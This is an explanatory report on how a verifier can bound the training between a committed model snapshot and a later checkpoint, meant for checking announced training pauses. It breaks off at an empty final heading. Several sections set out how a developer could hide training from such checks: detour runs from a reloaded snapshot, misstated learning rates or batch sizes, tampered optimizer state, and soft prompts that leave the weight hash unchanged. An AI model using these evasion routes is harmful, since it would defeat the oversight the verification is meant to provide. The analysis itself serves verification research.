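# Estimating how much training separates a later AI model from a committed snapshot

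## Two checkpoints and the question of how much training lies between them

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which determine what the model outputs for a given input. Training changes the weights, and developers save copies of them from time to time during training. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. Anyone who holds an earlier and a later checkpoint can ask how much training separates them. The question now matters in practice because developers have begun to announce pauses in training, and such an announcement is worth more if somebody outside the company can check it.

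OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September 2026, after its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. It was the company's second halt in three months, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* for the Associated Press. The first followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that attack as a sign of growing risk. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the company decides when the pause ends.

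Suppose a developer wants outsiders to be able to check that it has paused training. In March it saves the weights of its best model, publishes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file, and stops training. In September it deploys a model with a different hash. The developer says it only made a small repair. A verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or another government, wants to know whether that is true.

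### What the hash fixes

A standard public procedure computes the hash, typically a string of 64 characters, from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that gives that string. By publishing the string, the developer therefore commits to one exact set of weights without revealing them. This is called a hash commitment, and the committed weights are the snapshot. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes making this practice routine. A developer would file the hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, and could use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed.

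Comparing two hashes shows the verifier only whether two files are identical. If the developer changes a single weight in its last decimal place, the hash changes as much as if they had trained a new model from scratch. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash, so a changed hash doesn't prove that any training took place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) separate the question of whether two models are the same from the harder question of whether one derives from the other with only a few changes. For the harder question, they suggest tamper-proof logs of every change, which a developer has to start keeping before the dispute arises.

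The commitment shows that the snapshot existed in March, but the developer may have had a better checkpoint at the time and committed to the older one. Filing every checkpoint, as annawang suggests, would reduce this problem, provided the developer files them all.

To learn more than that the two models differ, the verifier needs both sets of weights. It first hashes the snapshot file it receives and checks the result against the string published in March. Then it can compare the two sets of weights. Anyone can do this if the developer releases its models openly, but most leading developers keep their weights secret, and for them the comparison would have to happen somewhere both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart describe a mutually trusted data center, which all parties believe will not leak what they bring into it, and estimate that it would take one to six years to develop. A less technical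 option may already be emerging. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training and deployment, though Apollo warns that the value of this will depend on how much access evaluators get in practice.

Even then the developer could show the verifier one file and serve customers from another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) addresses this problem with cryptographic proofs. A provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. With such proofs the verifier could be sure that the later model it was given is the one in use, but it still wouldn't know how much training separates that model from the snapshot.

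### Weights, updates and the weight delta

A model's weights are mostly stored in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, and a large model has billions of weights. Training changes them in small steps called updates. For each update, the training program takes a batch of data, measures the model's error on it, and calculates how steeply the error would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. These slopes form the gradient. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights, and a setting called the learning rate, written η, scales that change.

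In *Training Witnesses*, a system for certifying training runs, Liu and Sharma (2026) write the update as a function that takes the weights, the optimizer's internal state and a batch of data, and returns new weights and a new state. The state matters because common optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, so the same batch can change the same weights differently depending on earlier training. A verifier who has only two sets of weights can't see the state or the batches.

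Developers train a model in stages, and each stage updates the same weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, some procedure scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. A developer that broke its pause could have used any of these.

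The verifier works from the weight delta, which is the later model's weights minus the snapshot's, entry by entry. For a model with a single 2-by-2 matrix, the delta might look like this.

```
   snapshot          later model        weight delta
 0.50   -0.20       0.53   -0.20       0.03    0.00
 0.10    0.30       0.10    0.26       0.00   -0.04
```

There are several weight distances, each of which reduces the delta to one number. One is the delta's largest entry, ignoring the sign, which is 0.04. Another is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is 0.05.

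The simplest optimizer subtracts η times the gradient. With η = 0.01, one update produces this delta if the gradient has −3 in the top left corner, 4 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. Ten updates produce the same delta if each gradient is a tenth as large. The verifier can compute the delta exactly by subtraction, but can't get the number of updates from it alone. To infer anything about that number, the verifier has to know or assume something about how large each update was and how the updates added up.

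### Updates, data and compute

"How much training" can mean the number of updates, the amount of data or the amount of compute, and the gap between two checkpoints can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP. The usual estimate for training is

compute ≈ 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and T the number of tokens processed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) shows where the 6 comes from. Running a token through the model, the forward pass, costs about 2 operations per parameter, and working back through the model to get the gradient costs about twice that.

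If a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model for 1,000 updates on batches of a million tokens, the model processes a billion tokens and the run uses about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP. With batches four times as large, 1,000 updates take four times the data and four times the compute. "Data" is also ambiguous, because a developer can run through the same text repeatedly, which multiplies the tokens processed and the compute without adding new text. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that, in its own experiments, two runs with the same number of RL updates can differ in total compute for similar reasons.

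In RL, the formula leaves out a large amount of compute, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. Generation is a forward pass and takes about 2N FLOPs per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8N for each token of a generated answer, 2N to generate it and 6N to train on it. The total rises to 10N if the method also runs every answer through a reference model, a second model used for comparison with the one in training.

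That accounting assumes the developer trains on everything the model generates, which is often not the case. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of RL on an agent model with about 8 billion parameters, generation took 89% of the compute and training took 11%. One reason is that the training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and trains it on the differences in score. When all the attempts at a task score the same, there is nothing to learn, and the program drops them. Applied to the tokens the model trained on, the 6 × N × T formula would have counted about a ninth of the run's compute. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) similarly notes that if the model needs R attempts to get one correct answer to a hard problem, the developer must use compute on all R. With 100 attempts of equal length, generation takes about 33 times as much compute as one training pass over the correct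 answer.

A discarded answer never enters an update, so it leaves no direct mark on the weight delta. Even someone who perfectly reconstructed every update from the weights would miss most of the compute in a run like the one in *Divergent Paths*.

Two runs in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) show how much the measures can differ. Both trained a 3.09-billion-parameter model for 300 iterations, one with GRPO and the other with ES, which needs only forward passes.

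| Run | Iterations | Answers generated | Tokens generated | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 300 | 90,000 | 54.4 million | 3.4 × 10^17 |
| GRPO | 300 | 19,200 | 14.3 million | 4.4 × 10^17 |

The two runs have the same number of iterations. ES uses nearly four times as many tokens, but GRPO uses about 1.3 times as much compute because each of its tokens requires five times as much.

Even the compute figure depends on conventions. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts only the parameters active for a given token, while *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A verifier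 who compares a figure from the formula with one from chip records should therefore expect a gap, even if the developer is honest.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and who wants which

The true amount of training is at least the lower bound and at most the upper bound. A plain estimate, such as "about 2,000 updates", is neither kind of bound, because the true amount may be higher or lower.

The developer might declare that repairing the September model took 500 updates. If the verifier can establish a lower bound of 2,000, the declaration is false. If the lower bound is only 200, the verifier learns very little, because the developer could have run 500 updates or 200,000. To confirm the declaration, the verifier needs an upper bound near 500.

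A lower bound on the training between two checkpoints can expose a false declaration. A pause verifier mainly wants an upper bound, which can confirm a true declaration, because the rule it enforces is a limit on training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes training verification as checking that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a set number of FLOP. In the earlier proposal to monitor chips, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), governments would similarly want confidence that no large training run had broken the rules.

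David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, assumes that each side of a pause agreement would have an incentive to cheat. A developer that cheats wants the two checkpoints to look closer than they are, unlike a developer suspected of copying another's model, which wants the two models to look unrelated. Because the cheating developer controls the training run, it can choose methods that keep the verifier's estimate low. A statistic that tracks the amount of training well across ordinary models may therefore fail on that developer's model. An honest developer also wants a low estimate, but it has a reason to help the verifier prove that the figure is low, for example by keeping training records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, argue that a protocol built on such evidence could verify the amount of data and compute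 used to produce a set of weights.

David adds that the technical tools for verification are not ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers. Comparing weights is appealing largely for this reason, since it requires two files and no new hardware.

A pause may also permit some changes, so a different hash need not mean a violation. If someone finds that a deployed model helps attackers break into computers, few people would want the developer to wait until the pause ends to fix it. In an emergency, annawang's proposal would let the auditor clear one named checkpoint for early use, such as a patched model that counters a harmful one. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers already modify models between outside evaluation and release to customers, and they suggest limiting the size of the change if ending the practice proves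 impractical.

The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold of this sort for another purpose. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That threshold would be far too high for a pause, because a third of a frontier model's training compute is enough for an enormous training run, and any sensible allowance for repairs would be a tiny fraction of it.

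Whoever writes the allowance also has to choose its unit. If the agreement permits 500 updates but does not limit batch size, the developer can put as much data as it likes into each update. If the agreement instead limits FLOP but counts only the 6 × N × T FLOP used for training, the developer can generate unlimited answers and train on the best of them.

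## The fewest updates that could produce a given weight change

The verifier can use the weight delta to calculate a minimum number of updates, though not the exact number. If no single update can move a weight by more than s, a weight that moved by D needed at least D/s updates, rounded up. For example, if the limit is 0.01 and the weight moved by 0.04, there were at least four updates. The verifier can do this division for every weight and keep the highest result, because the run had at least as many updates as any one of its weights needed. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, made the same kind of calculation for a single stored value in a released robot simulator.

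The learning rate usually changes during a run, and s changes with it. Fu and Zheng (2023), in *Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates*, handle this case as part of a proof about how well trained models perform on new data. In their definition, an algorithm has bounded updates if no update, before the learning rate scales it, is longer than some constant L. The steps of a path can't add up to less than the straight-line distance between its ends, so after T updates the weights have moved by at most

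L × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T).

A verifier who knows the schedule can count the updates needed for this sum to reach D. One who knows only the highest learning rate can use it for every update, which gives a smaller but still valid count. The two counts can differ greatly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of Chinese open models, gives a peak learning rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the larger model and a final rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. If the developer resumed training at the final rate, it would need at least ten times as many updates to cover a given distance as the peak rate implies.

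The rest of the work is finding s, which depends on the optimizer.

### Gradient descent with clipping

Plain gradient descent doesn't limit how much one update can change the weights, because a gradient can be any size. A single update could therefore produce the whole 2-by-2 delta in the earlier example, which has a Euclidean length of 0.05.

Gradient clipping, which Fu and Zheng describe as common in practice, limits the length of each update. If the gradient's Euclidean length exceeds a threshold C, the program scales the gradient down to length C before applying the update. No update can then be longer than ηC. With C = 1 and η = 0.01, the same delta needs at least five updates.

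Many programs also use momentum, updating with a running sum of past gradients instead of only the latest one. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) notes that the optimizer itself does not bound such updates. Clipping still bounds them, but less tightly. If the program keeps 90% of the old sum each time and adds the new gradient, the sum can grow to C + 0.9C + 0.81C + …, which comes to 10C. A developer who carried that sum over from before the snapshot could produce the whole delta in one update.

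### Adam

*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced the optimizer that, with a small addition, became the standard for large language models. For each weight w, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients g and a running average v of their squares.

```
m  ←  β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
v  ←  β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
w  ←  w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

The settings β₁ and β₂ control how slowly a gradient's influence on the averages fades. At 0.9 the influence halves in about 7 updates, and at 0.999 in about 700. Adam corrects both averages for starting at zero, which gives m̂ and v̂. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

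An update therefore moves a weight by η times the ratio m̂/√v̂. If every gradient were a thousand times larger, m̂ and √v̂ would both grow a thousandfold and the update would stay the same. This is why Adam limits the size of an update even without clipping. With a constant gradient the ratio is exactly 1. It rises above 1 when gradients suddenly grow, because m reacts faster than v.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove how far it can rise. Each past gradient gᵢ has some share pᵢ in m̂, and its square has some share qᵢ in v̂. The shares in each average add up to 1. Provided β₂ is larger than β₁, old gradients count for more in v̂ than in m̂, and new ones for less. The shortfall is greatest for the newest gradient, whose share in v̂, after many updates, is c = (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁) times its share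 in m̂. So qᵢ is at least c × pᵢ for every gradient, and

v̂ = Σ qᵢgᵢ² ≥ c × Σ pᵢgᵢ² ≥ c × (Σ pᵢgᵢ)² = c × m̂².

The second inequality holds because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. It follows that m̂/√v̂ is at most 1/√c in size, and one update moves a weight by at most

s = η √((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)).

The limit on a single update is 10η for β = (0.9, 0.999), the default in PyTorch, and about 1.41η for (0.9, 0.95), which Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 used. These figures apply to a long run. If the developer starts with fresh averages, the first update can't exceed η, and with the default settings the limit is only about 3.1η at the hundredth update.

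A different inequality, Cauchy's, gives a sharper limit, which Fu and Zheng had already proved:

s = η (1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)).

This limit is 7.27η and 1.16η for the same two settings, and it holds only if β₁² is smaller than β₂. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) similarly finds that the limit stays constant only for some settings and grows without end during training for others. In its experiments, those other settings also made training unstable, so a developer who used them to avoid the limit would risk the same instability.

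| β₁, β₂ | Limit in Kingma and Ba | Simple proven limit | Sharper proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.999 | 3.16η | 10η | 7.27η |
| 0.9, 0.95 | η | 1.41η | 1.16η |

The limits on update size in the original Adam paper are too small to be safe. Miahi and Belilovsky fed Adam 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large constant ones, and with the default settings the ratio of update size to learning rate η peaked at 6.57, about twice what Kingma and Ba's formula allows. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* repeats part of that formula, (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), as a general bound. At (β₁, β₂) = (0.9, 0.95) it gives 0.45η, but a constant gradient moves a weight by η per update. A verifier who divides a weight change by a limit that is too small will overestimate the minimum number of updates and may accuse an honest developer.

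AdamW adds weight decay to Adam, subtracting ηλw at each update and so pulling every weight toward zero. This raises the limit on how far one update can move a weight by ηλ|w|, which is usually negligible. With λ = 0.1, as in *DeepSeek-V4*, and a weight of 0.02, the increase is 0.002η. But the developer also controls λ, and if ηλ were 1, a single update would erase every weight's old value.

### Muon

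Adam computes the update for each weight separately, whereas Muon, a newer optimizer, computes it for a whole matrix at once. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) notes that the developers of Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon, so a verifier is likely to encounter it. A comparable bound holds for Muon, but it requires a different measure of the distance between weights.

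A matrix stretches vectors by different factors along different directions. These factors are its singular values, and the largest is its spectral norm. Muon keeps a running sum of gradients and orthogonalizes it, which preserves the directions but sets every nonzero singular value to 1. It then multiplies the result by the learning rate η and subtracts it from the weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) explains that such an update changes a layer by at most η in spectral norm. If a weight matrix changed by D in spectral norm between the snapshot and the later model, at least D/η updates separate them. Muon orthogonalizes after summing, so a sudden jump in the gradients can't enlarge the step as it can in Adam.

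Training programs also multiply the update by a scaling factor, which varies between programs. *AdaMuon* (2025) gives it as 0.2√max(m, n) for a matrix with m rows and n columns. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Kimi K2 used the same 0.2 and DeepSeek-V4 used 0.18. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) instead uses the square root of the matrix's output size divided by its input size. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the limit is 12.8η with the factor in *AdaMuon* and η with the one in *Spectral Allocation*. The same delta and stated learning rate could therefore give minimum update counts that differ by a factor of almost 13, so the verifier has to see the training code to know which is right.

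The factor in *AdaMuon* keeps the root mean square of an update's entries (the square root of their average square) at 0.2η, whatever the shape of the matrix. If the delta's entries have a root mean square of 0.0003 and η is 3 × 10⁻⁶, there were at least 500 updates.

Exact orthogonalization is expensive, so Muon approximates it by applying a polynomial several times to push the singular values toward 1. Magakyan and colleagues show that very small ones never get there. After five rounds of a standard polynomial, any that started below about 0.003 are still at 0.1 or less. That only makes the update smaller, so the limit survives. Overshooting would be a problem, and it does happen with the coefficients in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), which match the common implementation. They define the polynomial

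3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵,

whose highest value, over the inputs it can receive here, is about 1.20. A careful verifier would therefore raise the limit by a fifth, which lowers the minimum number of updates by a sixth.

Muon updates only matrices inside the network. In DeepSeek-V4, AdamW trained the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization weights. For those parts, the verifier needs Adam's limit and their own learning rate, which can be very different from the matrices' rate. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports a tuned run with a learning rate of 0.49 for the embeddings and 0.018 for the matrices. A verifier who applied the matrices' rate to the embeddings could overstate the minimum number of updates many times over.

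### From a change of 0.003 to 708 updates, or 8

Suppose the weight that moved most differs from its snapshot value by 0.003, after allowing for rounding in the stored weights. The developer says it used Adam with β = (0.9, 0.95) and η = 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical learning rate for RL according to Miahi and Belilovsky. With these settings, one update can move a weight by at most 1.41η, or about 4.24 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing 0.003 by that gives 707.1, so there were at least 708 updates. The sharper limit raises the minimum to about 860.

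If the developer had declared 500 updates at these settings, the verifier would know that the declaration was false, but not which part of it. There may have been more updates, or the learning rate may have been higher. The same change needs at least 213 updates at η = 10⁻⁵, and at least 8 at 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is close to DeepSeek-V4's peak rate in pretraining. With PyTorch's default β settings and the original learning rate, the simple limit gives 100 updates instead of 708.

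Miahi and Belilovsky found that RL training became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the verifier could be sure that the developer had run the same kind of RL, a ceiling of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would still give a minimum of 425 updates. But their experiments used models of at most 7 billion weights and one family of RL methods, and a developer could also go back to pretraining at a much higher rate.

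The verifier also needs the batch size to convert updates into compute. For a model with 70 billion weights, the 6 × N × T formula gives 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The table shows the least compute that could have produced the change of 0.003, with β = (0.9, 0.95) throughout.

| Learning rate | Fewest updates | FLOP at 4 million tokens a batch | FLOP at 64,000 tokens a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
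| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 708 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The highest figure is about 5,500 times the lowest for the same two files, and the range can be wider still. The largest batches in *DeepSeek-V4* held 94.4 million tokens, and 708 updates of that size would take 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. A batch can also be as small as a single short text, so a verifier who knows nothing about the batch size gets almost no lower bound on compute. If the run used RL, generating answers would take additional compute not included in any of these figures.

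The bound is only as reliable as the evidence for the learning rate and the batch size. That evidence can't come from the two sets of weights or rest on the developer's word. A developer that wants the gap to look small has a reason to overstate the learning rate and understate the batch size, and could easily do both.

The verifier also has to assume that an optimizer made the change, because somebody who edits the file directly can move a weight any distance without training. Tampering with the optimizer's state would also break the bound, because the proof for Adam assumes that both averages came from the same gradients. If the developer set v close to zero by hand, the next update could be enormous.

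### Why real runs take more updates than the minimum

Even with every setting known, the true number of updates is probably well above the minimum. Training would reach the minimum only if some weight moved as far as the optimizer allows, in the same direction, at every update. In ordinary training, a weight's steps vary in both size and direction.

Individual updates are usually smaller than the limit. Miahi and Belilovsky say that the ratio m̂/√v̂ rarely exceeds 2 for realistic gradients and typically stays near 1, though they infer this from other measurements and did not track the ratio during training. Noise pushes it lower. A batch is a small sample of the data, so its gradient is a noisy version of the gradient over all of it. *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling* (2024) derives an approximate size for an Adam update when both averages have long memories:

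η / √(1 + variance/mean²),

where the mean and variance are those of the gradient for one weight. If the noise (the square root of the variance) is three times the mean, the update is about 0.32η. A batch 16 times as large cuts the noise to a quarter, and the update grows to 0.8η. The bound is therefore looser for runs with small batches. Kingma and Ba also expected updates to shrink as training approaches an optimum, where the gradients increasingly disagree.

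Successive updates also partly cancel. Suppose each update moves every weight by exactly η, up or down at random. After T updates, a typical weight is only about √T × η from its starting value. At η = 3 × 10⁻⁶, a change of 0.003 is 1,000η. A weight that always moved in the same direction would need 1,000 updates to change that much, but a typical weight moving at random would need about a million. The verifier looks at the largest change, however, and among 70 billion weights the one that drifts farthest should be nearly seven times as far from its starting value as a typical one. It would reach 0.003 after roughly 22,000 updates, about 30 times the minimum of 708.

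Real gradients are neither constant nor random, so this calculation can't replace the bound. But it shows that two runs with the same largest weight change, learning rate and optimizer could differ in length by a factor of more than twenty, even though the bound gives a minimum of 708 updates for both.

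## Why the two checkpoints alone set no upper limit

The minimum number of updates holds for every route from the snapshot to the later model. An upper bound would also have to hold for every route, but none exists because the developer can make the route as long as it likes.

The two checkpoints alone set no upper limit on how much training the developer ran, because it can run any number of extra updates that don't affect the later model. Suppose it can get from the snapshot to the later model in 500 updates. It could also train the snapshot for a million updates, store the result elsewhere, reload the snapshot and then run the same 500 updates. If it uses the same batches and settings on a system that gives repeatable results, the final file and its hash are identical. Any formula that uses only the two sets of weights therefore gives the same answer in both cases, although the developer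 ran 500 updates in one and 1,000,500 in the other.

The two checkpoints set no upper limit on training even if the weights didn't change. If the developer deploys the March snapshot itself in September, the hashes match and the weight delta is zero. The verifier then knows that the developer is using the March weights, but not whether it stopped training in between.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, that nobody can tell from a model's weights alone which data it was trained on. They consider a company that has to prove it removed somebody's data. A batch's gradient is an average over its examples, so two batches with no examples in common can have almost the same gradient. The company could therefore keep its model unchanged and present a false history in which other data produced the same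 updates. In their view, the company can only offer evidence about the procedure it followed.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that even a complete record of every batch and weight change can be false in this way. Researchers disagree about how practical such forgery is. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites one study that found exact forgery unrealistic and another that found it difficult and detectable. For linear regression and one-layer networks, its own analysis finds that the set of data that would work shrinks proportionally as the verifier tolerates less error. These objections matter to a verifier checking a training record, but they don't help against the detour, because the developer only has to reload a file.

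### Does discarded training matter?

One reply is that the verifier can ignore the million discarded updates because they left no trace in the later model. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, takes this position on a related question. It recommends leaving discarded versions and branches out when measuring training compute for safety thresholds, since information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model".

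The reply works in some cases. Suppose a hardware fault ruins a run, and the developer deletes the result and starts again from the snapshot with the same data and settings. The later model is no more capable than if the first run had never happened. If the rule concerns only what the deployed model can do, there is little reason to count the failed run.

If the rule limits training itself, the detour breaks it whatever happens to the resulting model. The developer may also have kept the million-update model for its own use. Even if it deleted that model, it may have learned something from the run that improves the later model.

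Data is one way to carry such knowledge over. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a real case that shows no sign of an attempt to hide training. DeepSeek first applied RL to a pretrained model, V3-Base, for 10,400 updates. The result, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on a mathematics competition for high-school students, up from 15.6%, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. So DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a small set of examples, some generated by R1-Zero, and applied RL again. The resulting model generated about 600,000 reasoning examples. As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes, DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on those examples and about 200,000 others. A final RL stage of 1,700 updates produced R1, which scored 79.8% on the same competition.

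If V3-Base were the snapshot and R1 the later model, only the last two stages would lie on the path between them. R1-Zero would be a discarded branch, yet training it took 101,000 of the project's 147,000 chip-hours, or 69%. The share off the path is higher than that because the first RL stage for R1 was also off the path, but DeepSeek doesn't report that stage's chip-hours separately.

Discarded runs can also show a developer which settings and methods work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of spending, and experiments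 tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of operations may be higher. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could copy the results for a fraction of the original cost. A developer could do the same with its own results by searching in secret for a good recipe, reloading the snapshot and applying the recipe in one short run.

Distillation can also pass what a discarded model learned to a later model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialist models and then using distillation to combine their abilities in the single released model.

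The developer may not even have to change the weights. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of models from before and after RL training and kept the earlier model's weights fixed. They used correct answers from the later model to train a "soft prompt", a list of 256 vectors inserted before the user's question. With this prompt, the earlier model recovered at least 90% of the gain from RL in 22 of 23 settings. In a standard test, one model with 32 billion weights fixed 24.9% of the software bugs without the prompt and 45.7% with it, while the RL-trained version fixed 44.1%. These figures may be slightly high because they report the best score among the prompts they evaluated.

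In such a case, the hash of the weights would still match the one published in March, so the verifier would have to inspect everything the developer loads alongside the weights. Trained vectors should at least be easier to spot than ordinary text. In one mathematics test, the soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap in behavior between the two models, while written instructions with the same aim closed at most 2.1%.

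For reasons like these, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats excluding discarded branches as a loophole and proposes counting all the compute a project uses. This rule is safer for a pause, but a verifier can't apply it by comparing weights.

### How weight decay erases the starting point

Even without a detour, the two checkpoints may say little about the length of a long run. Because of AdamW's weight decay, the snapshot's contribution fades as training continues. One update can be written as

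w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η m̂/√v̂,

where λ is the weight decay and the last term is Adam's usual step. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, show that this makes the weights a moving average of past updates. Recent updates count most, and the influence of older ones fades over a timescale of 1/(ηλ) updates.

With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, the timescale is about 33,000 updates. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 as the usual value of λ in training language models. Each update keeps 99.997% of the existing weight, so after 100,000 updates the snapshot's direct share is 0.99997^100,000, or about 5%.

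The 5% is the snapshot's direct contribution, the part of the old weights that remains in the new ones. It doesn't mean that the model has lost 95% of what it knew. The snapshot also determined where the later training began, and so influenced every gradient that followed. Bergsma and colleagues note that the moving-average view leaves out the way each update depends on the weights before it.

Weight decay also limits how far the weights can drift. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, analyze a simplified case in which noise dominates the gradients, so that the weights follow a random walk. Adam's steps tend to make the weights larger, while decay shrinks them in proportion to their size. The two effects balance when a typical weight has a size of

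√(η / 2λ),

which is 0.039 at the settings above. Kosson and colleagues found that their predictions held well in a variety of real networks.

The same random walk gives the distance from the snapshot. Suppose the snapshot's weights already have this typical size, and let k be the snapshot's remaining direct share. A typical weight then differs from its old value by

√(η / 2λ) × √(2(1 − k)).

As k falls toward zero, the distance approaches a ceiling of 0.055.

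| Updates since the snapshot | Snapshot's direct share | Typical change in a weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 0.0094 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.0279 |
| 33,000 | 37% | 0.0434 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 0.0534 |
| 200,000 | 0.2% | 0.0547 |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.001% | 0.0548 |

Early in the run, ten times as many updates roughly triple the distance. Between 200,000 and a million updates, the distance grows by about a tenth of a percent. To tell a run of 200,000 updates from a run of a million, the verifier would have to know the ceiling more precisely than a simplified model of training can predict it. In a real run, gradients may also hold some weights near their old values, which would lower the ceiling.

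The minimum number of updates the verifier can infer also levels off. In the random walk, the weight that moves farthest among 70 billion should change by about 0.37. Each update can change a weight by at most 1.41η for β = (0.9, 0.95), so the verifier would calculate a minimum of roughly 900 updates whether the developer had run 200,000 or a million.

This effect doesn't apply to weights trained without decay. Kosson and colleagues say it is common practice not to apply decay to biases (constants that a layer adds to its output), and Wang and Aitchison also exempted normalization layers in their experiments. A random walk in these weights has no such ceiling, so they may hold more information about a long run, though they are a small part of the model.

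### What a falling learning rate changes

Lowering the learning rate during training slows the fading. The snapshot's direct share after T updates is the product of all the factors (1 − ηλ), one for each update, and this is close to

exp(−λ × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)).

If the learning rate falls in a straight line from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to zero over 100,000 updates, the sum is half as large as at a constant rate, and the snapshot keeps a direct share of 22% instead of 5%. Bergsma and colleagues show that a falling rate also spreads the average more evenly over past updates, so earlier ones keep more influence. The developer can also vary the weight decay. Everett and Qiu (2026) test a schedule that makes the timescale grow throughout training in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*.

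Weight decay has little effect at the learning rates common in RL. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero at η = 3 × 10⁻⁶. With λ = 0.1, the weight-decay timescale would be 3.3 million updates, and the starting weights would keep a direct share of 99.7% after the full run of 10,400 updates. The levelling-off is therefore mainly a problem when a developer resumes pretraining at a high learning rate, whereas a detour can hide training of any kind.

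A falling learning rate can even bring the later model closer to the snapshot. Suppose the developer trains for 200,000 updates at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then 333,000 at 3 × 10⁻⁵. At the lower rate, the weights shrink toward a smaller equilibrium size. In the random-walk calculation, the typical distance from the snapshot falls from 0.055 to 0.043, which a run at the higher rate would reach after about 31,000 updates. A verifier who assumed a constant rate would therefore underestimate the full 533,000 updates by a factor of 17. A careful verifier might notice, however, that the weights had shrunk to about half their original size.

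### Assumptions that would restore an upper bound

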